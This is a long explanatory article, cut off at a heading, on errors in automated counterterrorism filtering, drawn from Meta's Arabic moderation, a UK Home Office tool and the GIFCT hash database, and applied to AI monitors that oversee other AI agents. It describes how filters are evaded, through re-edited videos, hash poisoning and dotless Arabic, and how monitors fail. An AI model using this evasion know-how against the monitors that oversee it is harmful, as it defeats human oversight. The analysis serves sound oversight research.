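# Lessons from automated counterterrorism content filtering for AI systems that monitor other AI systems

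## How automated filters work and how their errors are counted

Automated content filtering uses software to find, and often remove, material that breaks a law or a platform's rules. Online platforms have used it against terrorist propaganda on a large scale since about 2016, mainly through hash matching and classifiers. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint (its hash) with a list of fingerprints of files that someone has already judged to be violating. A classifier is a model that assigns an input to a category, such as "terrorist content", usually by comparing a score with a threshold. Large platforms have little choice but to automate because they receive so much material. *Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Identify Terrorist Content Online* (Macdonald, Mattheis and Wells) reports that YouTube users upload more than 500 hours of video every minute. Facebook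 removed more than 56 million items of terrorist propaganda in 2022, and it finds roughly 98% of such material before any user reports it.

AI developers now use classifiers and similar models to oversee other AI systems in three ways. Some classifiers screen users' requests to a model and the model's answers. Others decide whether to allow an AI agent's tool calls (actions taken through software, such as running a command or sending a web request) before they run. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an automatic approval step of this kind. In the third use, a monitor (an AI system that watches another AI system) reads the records of work after it is finished.

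Content filters have been used for about a decade, and journalists, researchers and regulators have documented many of their mistakes. To understand that record, readers need to know how a filter gets from an upload to a removal and how to count its errors.

### Matching known files

Hash matching starts when a human moderator judges a video or image to be terrorist content. The platform then computes a hash of the file, a short string of data that represents it, and adds the hash to a database. When a user later uploads a file, software computes its hash and flags the upload if the database contains the same or a close value. Platforms can share hashes without sharing users' personal data, which makes the industry's shared database possible.

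How easily a user can get round the system depends on the type of hash. A cryptographic hash changes completely if someone alters the colour of a single pixel, so it catches only exact copies. Most platforms therefore use perceptual hashes, which software derives from the visible features of an image, so that similar-looking images get similar hashes. The software measures how far apart two hashes are and declares a match if the distance is below some limit. A higher limit catches more edited copies, but also more innocent files that happen to look alike. Perceptual hashing is also vulnerable to what Macdonald and colleagues call poisoning, in which an attacker makes an image with the same hash as, say, a company's logo and gets that image into the database, so that the filter blocks the logo.

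The gunman in the Christchurch attack of March 2019 broadcast the shootings live on Facebook. Facebook reported that in the following 24 hours it blocked more than 1.2 million copies of the video at upload and removed another 300,000 after they had appeared. About one in five of the copies it found had therefore got past the matching at upload, and counting any copies it never found would raise that share. More than 800 visually distinct versions were circulating, some made by people who kept re-editing the video to defeat detection.

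Even a perfect match shows only that the new file is identical or nearly identical to the old one. A recruiter and a news editor can post the same execution video, and both uploads produce the same hash. The posts differ in the caption, the account and the reason for posting. Those differences can determine whether a post is lawful. European Union law, for instance, exempts material that people spread for education, journalism, art, research or countering terrorism. Macdonald and colleagues conclude that hash matching needs an appeals process with human review. A better hash would not remove that need, because the information that distinguishes the posts is not in the file.

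### Scoring new material

A hash database cannot recognise a video that nobody has reviewed before, so platforms use classifiers for new material. For *Automated Content Classification (ACC) Systems*, Winder, Marsden and Rotundo (2023) interviewed platforms, software vendors and industry experts about how they build these classifiers, on behalf of Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. Work usually begins when a policy team adds or changes a rule. Engineers gather examples, and annotators label each one as inside or outside the rule. During training, the model predicts a label for each example, the software measures how far the predictions are from the annotators' labels, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. These steps repeat until the model stops improving. Engineers hold back some of the labelled data to test the result. At a large platform,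 the whole process can take only days.

For posts that may signal support for Islamic State or al-Qaeda, Facebook uses a trained classifier to produce a score that estimates how likely each post is to violate the company's counterterrorism policies. Facebook automatically removes posts with very high scores and puts other high-scoring posts near the front of the queue for human moderators. The company chooses the cut-off score, or threshold, for each action, and its choice depends on how bad it thinks a wrongful removal is compared with a missed violation.

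Macdonald and colleagues trace many of such classifiers' mistakes to their training data. A classifier trained on one period's posts may treat a town's name as a sign of extremism long after the armed group that held the town has gone. Irony and sarcasm also cause errors, and many language tools work well only in English. Retraining on newer data helps with outdated associations, and the companies that Winder and colleagues interviewed retrain as often as every hour or as rarely as once a year. But if retraining runs automatically, nobody checks the updated model before its decisions affect users.

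### From flag to appeal

Platforms differ in what they do with flagged items. Winder and colleagues describe platforms that run each item through a long series of systems that tag it. Based on those tags, programmed rules either send the item to a reviewer or block it outright. According to Macdonald and colleagues, most classifiers for terrorist content only send items to review. A human reviewer can consider the caption, the account and the political setting, but this depends heavily on knowing the language and the groups involved.

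If the reviewer or the automatic rule finds a violation, the platform removes the item and the user may be able to appeal. The Santa Clara Principles, a set of standards for content moderation, call on platforms to tell users about a removal, give the reason and explain how to appeal. They also say that someone who took no part in the first decision should hear the appeal, and that the user should be able to submit further information. The chance to submit information matters a great deal after a hash match, because often only the user knows why they posted the file.

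Appeals also give a platform some information about its errors, but successful appeals undercount wrongful removals because many people never appeal. Appeals provide no information about misses, since nobody appeals against a decision to leave a post up. To estimate both kinds of error, someone has to check by hand a sample of everything the filter processed, including what it let through. Winder and colleagues found that platforms use moderators and outside experts to label samples of live data for this purpose.

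### Counting the errors

Each decision of a filter falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the item was harmful and whether the filter flagged it. Take an invented filter that checks 10,000 posts, 100 of them terrorist content:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist content | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Everything else | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

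The base rate is the share of all items the filter examines that are harmful, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter wrongly flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful items that it lets through, here 20 of 100, or 20%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 80 of 278, or about 29%. Ofcom's *Legal framework, impact assessment and glossary* defines the two error rates and precision the same way.

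A filter that wrongly flags 198 of 9,900 harmless posts has a false positive rate of 2%. If it flags 278 posts in total, 71% of its flags are wrong. The false positive rate is easy to misread as the share of flags that are wrong, and a company that wants to publish a reassuring number has an obvious reason to prefer it, although someone whose post has been removed has more reason to care about the share of wrong flags.

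Accuracy, which Ofcom's glossary defines as the proportion of all decisions that are correct, is even less useful. This filter's accuracy is 97.8%, but a filter that flagged nothing would reach 99%.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the engineers raise it so that the filter flags only 60 of the terrorist posts and 40 of the others, precision rises from 29% to 60%, but the miss rate doubles to 40%. Lowering both error rates together requires a better classifier or more information about each post. All of this also applies to a monitor of AI agents, which checks tool calls or records of work instead of posts.

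### The Home Office tool

In February 2018 the UK Home Office announced software to detect Islamic State videos, which ASI Data Science had developed with £600,000 of government money. Kirka (2018) reported in *UK unveils new technology to fight extremist content online* that the software analysed sound and images for "subtle signals" of propaganda. According to the Home Office's press release, *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online*, it detected 94% of Islamic State propaganda "with 99.995% accuracy", and out of one million randomly selected videos, "only 50 would require additional human review".

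The Home Office and ASI conceded to Channel 4 FactCheck, for *The government is fighting ISIS online but could it censor journalists*, that this last claim was wrong. The 50 are only the videos that the tool wrongly labels as propaganda. Reviewers would also have to look at every video that it labels correctly, because they cannot tell the two apart without looking. The developer's own figures, quoted in Graham Cluley's *UK Government announces tool to detect and block extremist videos*, are consistent with this correction. The tool typically flagged 0.005% of videos that did not come from Islamic State, or 250 a day on a site with five million daily uploads. The "99.995% accuracy" is therefore one minus the false positive rate and does not measure how often a flag is right.

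To find that out one needs the base rate, and the press release does not include one. Suppose that 10 videos in a million are propaganda. The tool catches 94% of them, or about 9, and wrongly flags about 50 of the rest. Precision is then 9.4 divided by 59.4, or about 16%, so that roughly five flags in six point at an innocent video. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of harmful items that the filter detects and *f* the false positive rate, then

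precision = (*d* × *b*) / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

If the base rate were ten times as high, at 100 propaganda videos per million, the tool would catch 94 of them with the same 50 false flags, and precision would rise to 65%. If it were a tenth as high, at one per million, the tool would catch about one video for every 50 false flags, and precision would drop to about 2%. Precision changes even though the software is identical in all three cases. Half the flags would be right at a base rate of about 53 propaganda videos per million.

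A flag from this tool is strong evidence, because the tool is 18,800 times as likely to flag a propaganda video as a harmless one (0.94 divided by 0.00005). But if only 10 videos in a million are propaganda, the odds that a video is propaganda are about 1 to 100,000 before it is flagged. Multiplying those odds by 18,800 still leaves them at less than 1 to 5, so most flags are false. If the filter succeeds and propagandists give up on a platform, its precision falls, because there is less propaganda to catch but there are about as many false flags. Precision will also differ between platforms. The Home Office meant the tool largely for smaller services such as Vimeo and Telegra.ph, and any service that Islamic State's supporters favoured would have had a higher base rate, and so more reliable flags, than one they ignored.

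Whether it is acceptable for only 16% of flagged videos to be propaganda depends on what happens after a video is flagged. If a person watches each one, 59 videos per million is a light load, and John Gibson of ASI reasonably called the error rate "very operationally plausible". The press release also described platforms building the tool into the upload process so that most propaganda never reaches the internet. If the software blocks videos at upload without human review, it suppresses about five innocent videos for each piece of propaganda, and their owners have to find out and complain.

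The 50 false flags also came from a test on randomly chosen videos, most of which look nothing like Islamic State propaganda. The errors could well be concentrated in the few that do. If 1,000 of the million videos showed the war in Syria and all 50 false flags were among them, the false positive rate for Syrian war footage would be 5%, a thousand times the published figure, and the published figure would still be correct. The rate for war footage is the one that matters to people who film or report on the war. FactCheck asked ASI whether the tool flagged such footage more often. Gibson did not know, though ASI had tested the tool on the examples most likely to fool it and had trained it hard to avoid this error.

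The 94% detection rate also needs careful interpretation. ASI trained the tool on more than 1,000 videos and concentrated on a "canon" of official or near-official productions from Islamic State's media agencies, which Gibson described as highly produced. Homemade videos by individual supporters may have fallen outside this canon, and the published figures don't include a miss rate for them. ASI also said that users could configure the software to detect 94%, which implies that other thresholds were possible and that the two headline numbers describe only one of them. Cluley points out that anyone could write a program that detects 100% of extremist videos by flagging every video.

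In 2018 the government had no plans to make companies use the tool. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can now order a service to use accredited technology against terrorist content that users share publicly. To be accredited, the technology must meet minimum standards of accuracy. The government published the final standards in September 2026 as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), where CSEA means child sexual exploitation and abuse. Ofcom's *[DRAFT] Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (2026), from May, required developers to measure their tools' false positive rate but set no maximum. Instead, assessors would give the developer's evidence five points, one point or none on each question, and a tool would need 80 out of 100 on performance metrics.

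Ofcom acknowledges the base-rate problem in its *Consideration of additional stakeholder responses to our December 2024 Technology Notices Consultation* (2026). It expects detection tools to work mainly among harmless material, and accepts that a realistic test set might have to be just as unbalanced. This matters because a test on equal numbers of propaganda and harmless videos would give the Home Office tool a precision above 99.99%. Yet Ofcom did not recommend independent performance testing as part of the standards. It proposes to consider testing how well a tool suits a particular platform later, when deciding whether to issue an order. That is somewhat reasonable because precision varies so much between platforms, but it means a tool can be accredited on evidence produced only by its developer.

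### Failures outside the error counts

Error rates describe how a filter performed at one time on one set of test material. A filter with excellent rates can still go wrong in ways that error counts don't show, and three of these are worth asking about separately for any content filter or AI monitor.

Mission creep is the extension of a system to targets, users or purposes beyond those for which its makers justified and tested it. This could easily have happened with the Home Office tool, because other armed groups in Syria put out videos that an outsider could hardly tell from Islamic State's. FactCheck gives the example of Kateeba al-Kawthar, which the UK government lists as a separate terrorist organisation. A platform could have started acting on flags for such groups without changing the code. The published rates would not have applied to those groups, because ASI had measured them for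 Islamic State videos.

Opacity is the inability of affected people or outsiders to learn what a system flagged, under which rule and with what error rate. ASI kept the exact details of its tool secret so that terrorists could not decode it. That motive is reasonable, but because of the secrecy FactCheck could not establish how narrowly the tool was aimed. Macdonald and colleagues similarly complain that companies do not publish their training data, so nobody else can verify the labels on which the reported accuracy rests. Publishing the features that trigger a flag would help propagandists a good deal, but a company could publish its false positive rate on Syrian news footage and help them very little.

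An accountability gap exists when nobody with the power to correct an error has a duty to find, explain or repair it. Ordinary business decisions can create one. A platform may buy its classifier from one company and hire its moderators through another, and Macdonald and colleagues note that oversight of such third-party providers is weaker than oversight of the platforms themselves. Winder and colleagues describe how routine data management can have a similar effect. Users complain about a model and engineers suspect the training data, but they cannot confirm the cause because the company has already deleted the data under its retention policy. A user might then win an appeal and get a video back while the model continues to flag other people's videos for the same reason.

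## Meta's removal of Arabic-language posts

Meta has removed many harmless Arabic posts as terrorist content, and its own staff had described the problem by 2020. In 2021, when the company was still called Facebook, former product manager Frances Haugen disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents, and a consortium of news organisations read redacted copies. In one document, dated December 2020, employees reviewed moderation across the Middle East and North Africa. According to WIRED's *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close*, they wrote that the algorithms for detecting terrorist content in Arabic wrongly flagged posts 77% of the time. A Facebook spokesperson said the figure was wrong and that the company had seen no evidence of such poor performance.

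### What the 77% measures

The 77% figure must be the share of flagged posts that were harmless, which means the algorithms had a precision of 23%. The phrase could also mean that they flagged 77% of all harmless posts, but that reading is not believable. Arabic was the third most common language on Facebook, and a filter with a false positive rate of 77% would have flagged most of what Arabic speakers wrote on any subject.

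A filter can have a tiny false positive rate even if 77% of its flags are wrong. Suppose that one million Arabic posts include 1,000 terrorist ones and that the filter catches 800 of these. If 77% of its flags are wrong, it has flagged about 3,480 posts, of which about 2,680 are harmless. That is a false positive rate of roughly 0.3%. The filter was far better than chance, although WIRED calls the 77% "worse than a coin flip". A coin flip would flag half of all the posts, and 99.9% of its flags would be wrong.

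How bad this was depends on what happened after a flag, and the press accounts differ on that. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism*, an Associated Press story based on the same documents, attributes the 77% to human moderators. If the figure describes flags that people then checked, many of the errors may not have affected users, but if it describes decisions after review, about three in four removals were wrongful. Neither article explains how Facebook's staff calculated the figure, so it is best treated as a rough internal estimate that the company disputes.

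Other statements in the documents support the same conclusion, though. "We were incorrectly enforcing counterterrorism content in Arabic," one employee wrote. The documents also give an error rate of nearly one half for appeals. MPR News applies this rate to Arabic takedowns in general, while WIRED applies it to disabled advertiser accounts. People who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, so the rate can't be extended to all removals.

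Facebook's public statistics could not have exposed the problem. Human Rights Watch (2021) cites Facebook's report that, between April and June 2021, its automated tools found 99.7% of the content it acted on under its dangerous-organisations policy before any user flagged it. That percentage is a share of the content Facebook judged to be in violation, so a harmless post that the software finds and Facebook wrongly removes counts as a success.

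### The list, the rule and the reviewers

Meta keeps a list of people and organisations, including Hamas and Hezbollah, that it bans from its platforms as dangerous. The top tier covers terrorist, hate and criminal groups and draws on the US government's public lists of terrorists and drug traffickers, but Meta keeps its own longer list secret. It showed the top tier to the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that Meta funds to review its moderation. The Board's March 2024 opinion, *Referring to designated dangerous individuals as "Shaheed"*, reported that Meta had added fewer than 1,000 entries in 2022 and had used its process for removing names fewer than 10 times.

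Until December 2023, Meta did not allow users to praise anyone in the top tier. Users could report on such people, discuss them neutrally or condemn them, but moderators often failed to apply these exceptions. MPR News found that criticism, satire and simple mentions of listed groups could all lead to a takedown. The Oversight Board reversed several removals, including that of an Urdu-language newspaper's post about a Taliban announcement on girls' education.

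Such a rule restricts far more speech in some places than in others. Hamas governed Gaza, and the policy made no exception for praise of a listed group's work as a government, so a resident who praised a local official's decision could break a counterterrorism rule. Violations also bring heavier penalties than hate speech does. People disagree about how much of the policy US law requires. Human Rights Watch argues that, as far as is publicly known, the law does not stop listed groups from using free platforms. Meta cites its legal obligations, and the law does forbid "material support" for foreign terrorist organisations, but it's less clear that a user's praise of Hamas amounts to such support from Meta.

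A moderator who applies this rule has to tell praise from reporting or mockery, which takes a good command of the language. Employees who studied Facebook's handling of Arabic called Arabic "a family of languages", many of them mutually incomprehensible. Moroccan staff in Casablanca did most of the review, and the employees who studied it considered errors on posts from outside North Africa "virtually guaranteed".

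Facebook also made mistakes with North African posts, including those of Hosam El Sokkari, a former head of the BBC's Arabic service. In 2020 he could not livestream because Facebook had decided that a 2017 post in which he criticised a conservative Muslim cleric, in Egyptian Arabic, promoted terrorism. An algorithm had flagged the post and human reviewers had confirmed the decision. Facebook later locked his account over several other posts. When the company investigated, it found that staff who reviewed a set of his posts had wrongly acted against them 90% of the time, and it restored the posts.

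Human review did not reliably correct the software and could make it worse, because the classifiers learn from reviewers' decisions. If Moroccan reviewers misread Palestinian posts as praise for terrorism, those decisions become training examples, and the classifier learns to flag similar posts, which then go to the same reviewers. More training data of this kind would not help, and good data was scarce. Staff wrote that they "barely" had enough content to train and maintain the one Arabic classifier, and a lead engineer thought it impossible to build separate systems for the dialects. According to a 2019 document, properly training a hate-speech classifier for a single market required 4,000 manual reviews a day.

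### The #AlAqsa block

In May 2021 a dispute over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into eleven days of war between Israel and Hamas. On 7 May Israeli police entered the al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, during prayers. As people posted about the clashes there, Instagram hid the hashtag #AlAqsa from its search results. Human Rights Watch reviewed four screenshots of Instagram limiting posts that used the hashtag or showed the demonstrations.

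Facebook apologised and said its algorithms had mistaken the Al-Aqsa mosque for the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades, an armed group under US sanctions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). The consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) later got a different account from inside the company. Its *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* (2022) reports that a worker at one of Meta's outsourcing contractors added #AlAqsa to Meta's list of blocked hashtags while copying terms from an updated US Treasury list, which included the Al Aqsa Brigade.

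If BSR's account is right, the error came from a blocklist rather than a classifier, so a more accurate model would not have prevented it. A blocklist has no score or threshold and acts on every post that contains a listed term, so one person's mistake affected all posts with the hashtag at once, when the hashtag mattered most. Reviewing a few dozen of those posts before approving the entry probably would have caught the mistake, since people had used the hashtag extensively for the mosque, but Meta required no such check. BSR recommended that a Meta employee approve each keyword that a contractor wants to add, and that the company vet new entries for quality.

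The block also shows how an accountability gap can hide the source of a mistake. Facebook first blamed its algorithms, suggesting a technical fault that engineers would fix. BSR describes a fault in who could change the list and who checked the change.

### Attempts to measure the errors from outside

Meta commissioned BSR's review and had begun planning it before the Oversight Board called in September 2021 for an independent examination of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. The review was also meant to answer that call. Between September 2021 and April 2022, BSR interviewed Meta's staff and affected users, read individual cases and analysed internal enforcement data on posts from Israel and Palestine.

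The review found wrongful removals and missed violations in both Arabic and Hebrew. Wrongful removals were more common in Arabic, even after adjusting for the number of speakers, and Meta's systems proactively detected potentially violating Arabic content at a much higher rate. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. In Hebrew the larger problem was missed violations, which worsened when the company lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors just before the crisis. On peak days cases rose to as much as ten times the usual number, and Meta did not have enough reviewers for either language.

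BSR concluded that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression and their ability to share what was happening to them. It found no intentional bias, but it did find several instances of what it called unintentional bias, where neutral-looking rules and uneven tools affected Arabic speakers more. Some of the harm lasted because wrongful removals left strikes on users' records, which stayed there if users never appealed and could reduce how many people saw their later posts. Meta did not notify people when it reduced the visibility of their posts.

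BSR acknowledges that nobody knew what share of Arabic or Hebrew posts in the region broke the rules, which seriously limits its review. Without that base rate, a higher detection rate in Arabic could reflect a more biased system, more violations or both. The individual cases show that Meta wrongly removed some posts, and the per-user comparison suggests that this happened more to Arabic speakers, but BSR published no error rate that could confirm or replace the 77%.

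Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, examined the removed posts themselves. On 23 May 2021 one of the researchers, who had about 10,000 Facebook followers, published a form on his account asking Arab users to submit posts that Facebook had deleted. They received 588 responses in two weeks and kept the 448 that had the full text and enough detail. They then hired 106 Arabic-speaking annotators and assigned ten to each post to judge it against a translated summary of Facebook's standards. The annotators did not know that the posts came from Facebook or had been deleted. The researchers also mixed in 50 test posts with obvious answers and excluded annotators who got more than a fifth of them wrong.

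For 53% of the deleted posts, at least seven of the ten annotators found no violation. For 33%, at least seven found one, and opinion was more evenly split on the other 15%. The annotators readily recognised hate speech, including hate speech against Jews, and disagreed with Facebook mainly about posts supporting Palestinians or the armed groups that fight Israel.

The posts came from people in one researcher's extended network who felt strongly enough to fill in a form, so they are not a random sample of Facebook's removals. Of these participants, 93% considered Facebook "highly biased", about 44% were in Egypt, and only 4% were in Palestine. The 53% therefore can't be used as an error rate for Arabic moderation, or even for moderation of the 2021 war, but it does show that many removals looked wrong to careful Arabic-speaking readers.

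A second difficulty is that Facebook and the annotators disagreed partly about who counts as a terrorist. About 41% of the posts concerned Palestinian armed groups and their leaders. One asked God to have mercy on Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas, and no annotator thought it should come down. Facebook's rules at the time prohibited praise for listed figures. The annotators' summary banned praise for "individuals engaged in terrorist activity" but did not name any, and many Arabs would not put Yassin in that category. A moderator who followed Facebook's list perfectly would therefore still have scored badly with these annotators. Magdy and colleagues ask whether the algorithms or the annotators misapplied the standards, but their data cannot answer the question.

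Two thirds of the participants had appealed, but only 16, or about one in twenty of those who appealed, got the restriction on their account lifted. If even half of the annotators' verdicts were right, Meta's appeals process failed to correct most of the mistakes users appealed.

### The word "shaheed"

Meta's former rule on the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", led to bad removals even when posts were classified correctly under it. Meta treated the word as praise whenever it referred to someone on its banned list, with no exception for news, neutral discussion or condemnation. The company told the Oversight Board that the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

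Arabic speakers and many Muslims use "shaheed" much more broadly, for victims of accidents, disasters and war, and some families use it as a name. New Zealand's government used the plural for the people killed in the Christchurch mosques. As the Board pointed out, Meta's rule would remove a resident's complaint about potholes if the road was named after a listed "shaheed". It would also remove a human rights worker's post condemning a state for executing a listed man if the post used the word for him.

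Removing both posts would have been correct under Meta's written rule, so an audit that compared moderators' decisions with that rule could find precision close to 100% even if much of the removed material was harmless. The Board believed that the ban also caused removals that were wrong under the rule itself, because it discouraged moderators from reading the context and they removed posts about people who were not on the list.

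Meta began reconsidering the ban in 2020 but could not agree on a replacement, and in February 2023 it asked the Board for advice. The Board recommended that Meta remove a post calling a listed person "shaheed" only if the post breaks another rule or contains one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a stated intent or call to use or carry one, or a reference to an attack that Meta includes in its list of violent events. A post with one of these signals could still be allowed as reporting, neutral discussion or condemnation.

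After the Hamas attacks of October 2023, the Board delayed its opinion to test this advice. Researchers it commissioned examined more than 12,000 public posts that used the word and found two that supported Hamas. They could see only posts that Meta had left up, and Meta had been removing the posts most likely to praise Hamas, so the low count is weaker evidence than it appears. But Meta, which could also see the removed posts, reported no change in how people used the word.

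A minority of the Board wanted to keep the ban or adopt a stricter alternative. Terrorist organisations use "shaheed" to glorify killers, and the promise of that honour can help them recruit. Nobody had good data on how much harm the word did or how many innocent posts the ban removed, and some members thought a company should err towards safety when it is that uncertain. Reviewers also apply a simple rule consistently, and Meta warned that an alternative requiring them to establish the context first would need much more human review and lead to many more errors.

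The majority answered that Meta would keep its bans on glorification, support and incitement, so dropping the presumption about one word would give terrorists little extra freedom to post. That seems right for "shaheed", because its harmless uses are so common. The argument would be weaker for a slogan that hardly anyone except a group's supporters uses.

*PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed" (شهيد)*, Meta's running response to the opinion, shows that the company first hesitated over the Board's three signals because it had proposed six. Meta then labelled a sample of real posts from the markets where the word is common, found that the Board's version caught the most potentially harmful content, and in July 2024 committed to adopting it in full. The Board had also asked for the precision and recall (the share of violating content that a system finds) of Meta's terrorism classifiers,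 in a form that allows comparison between languages. Meta had disputed the 77% figure in 2021, but it replied that it did not intend to collect and share this data. It also refused to publish the number of names on its banned list, saying that totals without the full list would be "data without meaning".

### Missed violations in other languages

Meta wrongly removed posts in Arabic, but in many other languages it moderated very little. In 2020 it had no classifiers for hate speech in Oromo or Amharic, TechCentral reports, although Ethiopia was among the countries where it considered violence most likely. An internal study of the RSS, an Indian Hindu nationalist organisation, reported that without Hindi and Bengali classifiers "much of this content is never flagged or actioned", according to Platformer's *The tier list*. One RSS user had generated more than 30 million views. In Afghanistan,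 Facebook had not translated its community standards into Pashto or Dari, which made it harder for users to report abuse.

Arabic speakers faced both wrongful removals and harmful posts that stayed up. BSR found that Meta had left up praise of Hamas and incitement against Israelis. ISD's *The Facebook Papers* (2021), a notice from a research institute that helped Politico review the documents, reports that efforts to curb hate speech in the Arab world were not working. Some people had also learned to evade the filters by writing Arabic without its dots. Israel Hayom (2021) reports that this got past Instagram's hate-speech detection. Activists used this method to protect legitimate posts, but it works equally well for illegitimate ones.

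Most of these examples concern hate speech and incitement, so they do not show that Meta should have enforced its terrorism rules more strictly, but they do make loosening enforcement in general look unattractive. A higher threshold for removing Arabic posts would have spared some innocent ones and let through more of the praise for violence that Meta was already missing. To reduce both kinds of error, Meta needed reviewers who knew the dialects and classifiers trained on their decisions. The same kind of investment would have reduced the misses in Amharic or Bengali. A data scientist who left Facebook in December 2020 complained that one person handled data science on violence and incitement for the whole world, and urged the company to hire more people, saying it could afford to.

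### Enforcement since 2024

Meta's current policy bans glorification and support of the groups and people in its top tier, along with "unclear references" to them. The ban on unclear references replaced part of the old ban on praise in December 2023, and it means users must make their intentions clear. Meta can remove a photograph of a listed leader if it is posted without a caption. Classifiers still look for violations, and Meta ranks the posts it sends to reviewers by severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. Reviewers' decisions still train many of the classifiers, so the quality of those decisions matters as much as it did in 2020.

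In January 2025 Meta announced that it would partly scale back automated enforcement, relying more on users' reports for less severe violations while still searching proactively for illegal and high-severity content. Meta treats violations of its dangerous-organisations policy as severe, so the change did not end automated searches for terrorist material. *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) gives Meta's estimate that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding action against large spam attacks. Meta then switched off some error-prone systems, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. It reported that mistakes in the United States fell by half within a quarter, while users saw about the same amount of violating content for most types of violation.

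These results suggest that Meta had been removing a lot of material for little benefit. But they cover all its rules together, and the halving applies only to the United States, so they don't show whether Meta now removes fewer of Arabic speakers' posts under its terrorism rules. Meta has also begun using large language models to take posts out of the review queue when the models are highly confident that the posts don't break its rules. It reports that the models outperform human reviewers in some policy areas, but it doesn't name the areas or the languages.

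The most relevant change for Arabic came in November 2024, when Meta launched a system that detects a post's dialect and sends it to the moderators most likely to understand it. BSR had recommended this more than two years earlier. In its final update on the BSR review, in December 2025, Meta said it expected the system to reduce errors but gave no figures from its first year of use (Meta, 2025). The company counted 16 of the 21 recommendations as fully implemented. It was still working on a way to report how many posts it removes at governments' request, and it had stopped work on tracking how much hateful content targets particular groups. Citing higher priorities, it also set aside a plan to give users more specific reasons for strikes in areas where its notices still lack them.

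## The shared database of terrorist-content fingerprints

Meta's errors with Arabic posts affected people on Meta's own platforms. But companies also share hashes of files they have judged to be terrorist content, so one company's mistake can affect another company's users. The best-known shared list belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit that Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Microsoft launched in 2017. Borelli (2025), in *Negotiating Responses to Online Terrorism Threats in the EU*, describes the launch as one of the voluntary steps the companies took to try to avoid costly regulation.

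At the end of 2025 the database contained about 2.4 million hashes, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*. They represent about 408,000 distinct items (329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts). Each item has about six hashes on average, probably because the database accepts both exact and perceptual hashes and because people keep re-editing the same footage. Nearly 120,000 of the hashes relate to a single killing in Udaipur, India, in 2022.

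The number of hashes grew by about 123,500 in 2025, but the number of distinct items stayed at 408,000. Members may have mostly added new versions of material already in the database, or they may have removed about as many items as they added. GIFCT doesn't publish the number of removals, but it gives 123,500 as both the number of hashes members added and the net increase. Those figures can both be right only if members removed almost nothing.

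GIFCT had 39 members by the end of 2025. Seven joined that year, including TikTok, Roblox, GitHub and Anthropic, while X (formerly Twitter) left to concentrate on its own safety work. Members do not have to use the hashes. GIFCT names 23 companies and services that have connected to the database or are connecting, and Anthropic is not among them.

### How a hash reaches another platform

An entry usually starts when a member company finds a file on its platform and judges it to be terrorist or violent extremist content. The company computes a hash and attaches labels that describe the content and any group behind it. If the file fits GIFCT's taxonomy, its written criteria for inclusion, the company adds the hash to the database without sharing a copy of the file. GIFCT can also create hashes itself.

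Another member can then check uploads to its own platform against the database. In GIFCT's diagram, the software flags any match for human review, and the platform acts under its own policies. GIFCT stresses that adding a hash does not prompt any "direct or automatic action" on another member's platform.

GIFCT's statement describes the database correctly, but a platform can still program its own software to remove every match. Platforms seem to do this. *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights based on interviews with company staff, officials and outside experts, says that platforms take down hash matches automatically. One company expert said that software stops users from uploading a known file again, even in a slightly altered form. Facebook's response to the Christchurch attack also suggests automatic removal, since no team could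 have looked at every copy of the video that the company blocked at upload. The interviews do not separate matches with GIFCT's hashes from matches with a platform's own, so they don't show how many members automate removals based on the shared list.

GIFCT also says that each member makes an "independent determination" about a match. On a platform that removes matches automatically, that may amount to a single decision to trust the list, made when engineers set up the system. The company that added the hash has then in effect decided what users of another platform may post. The second platform must handle their complaints, although nobody there has judged the file. Those users can't appeal to the company that did judge it, and they probably don't know it was involved.

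### From a UN list to behaviour labels

At first, members could add only images and videos from entities on the UN Security Council's sanctions list for al-Qaida and ISIL (Islamic State). GIFCT's web page on the database instead names the Council's broader Consolidated Sanctions List as the starting point. With either list, an outsider could look up whether a group was covered.

The al-Qaida and ISIL list could not cover a far-right attacker. After the Christchurch shootings in March 2019, GIFCT began to accept footage that attackers had livestreamed or recorded of their own violence. Companies and governments also began to use the term "terrorist and violent extremist content". Borelli calls the term convenient because it avoids the political argument over what counts as terrorism.

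GIFCT (2021) then announced a review of the taxonomy, citing an "ever-widening and more troubling" grey zone of content. After the review, members could add attackers' manifestos, branded propaganda documents and links to web pages that host such material. GIFCT no longer follows any single government list. A hash can carry a label for an entity on the UN list, a particular attack or a type of behaviour, or more than one of these.

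At the end of 2025, about 13% of the hashes had an attack label and about 92% had a behaviour label. Of the behaviour labels, about 76% were for glorifying terrorist acts, 16% for graphic violence, 6% for recruitment and instruction, and 2% for imminent and credible threats.

### Mission creep or correction

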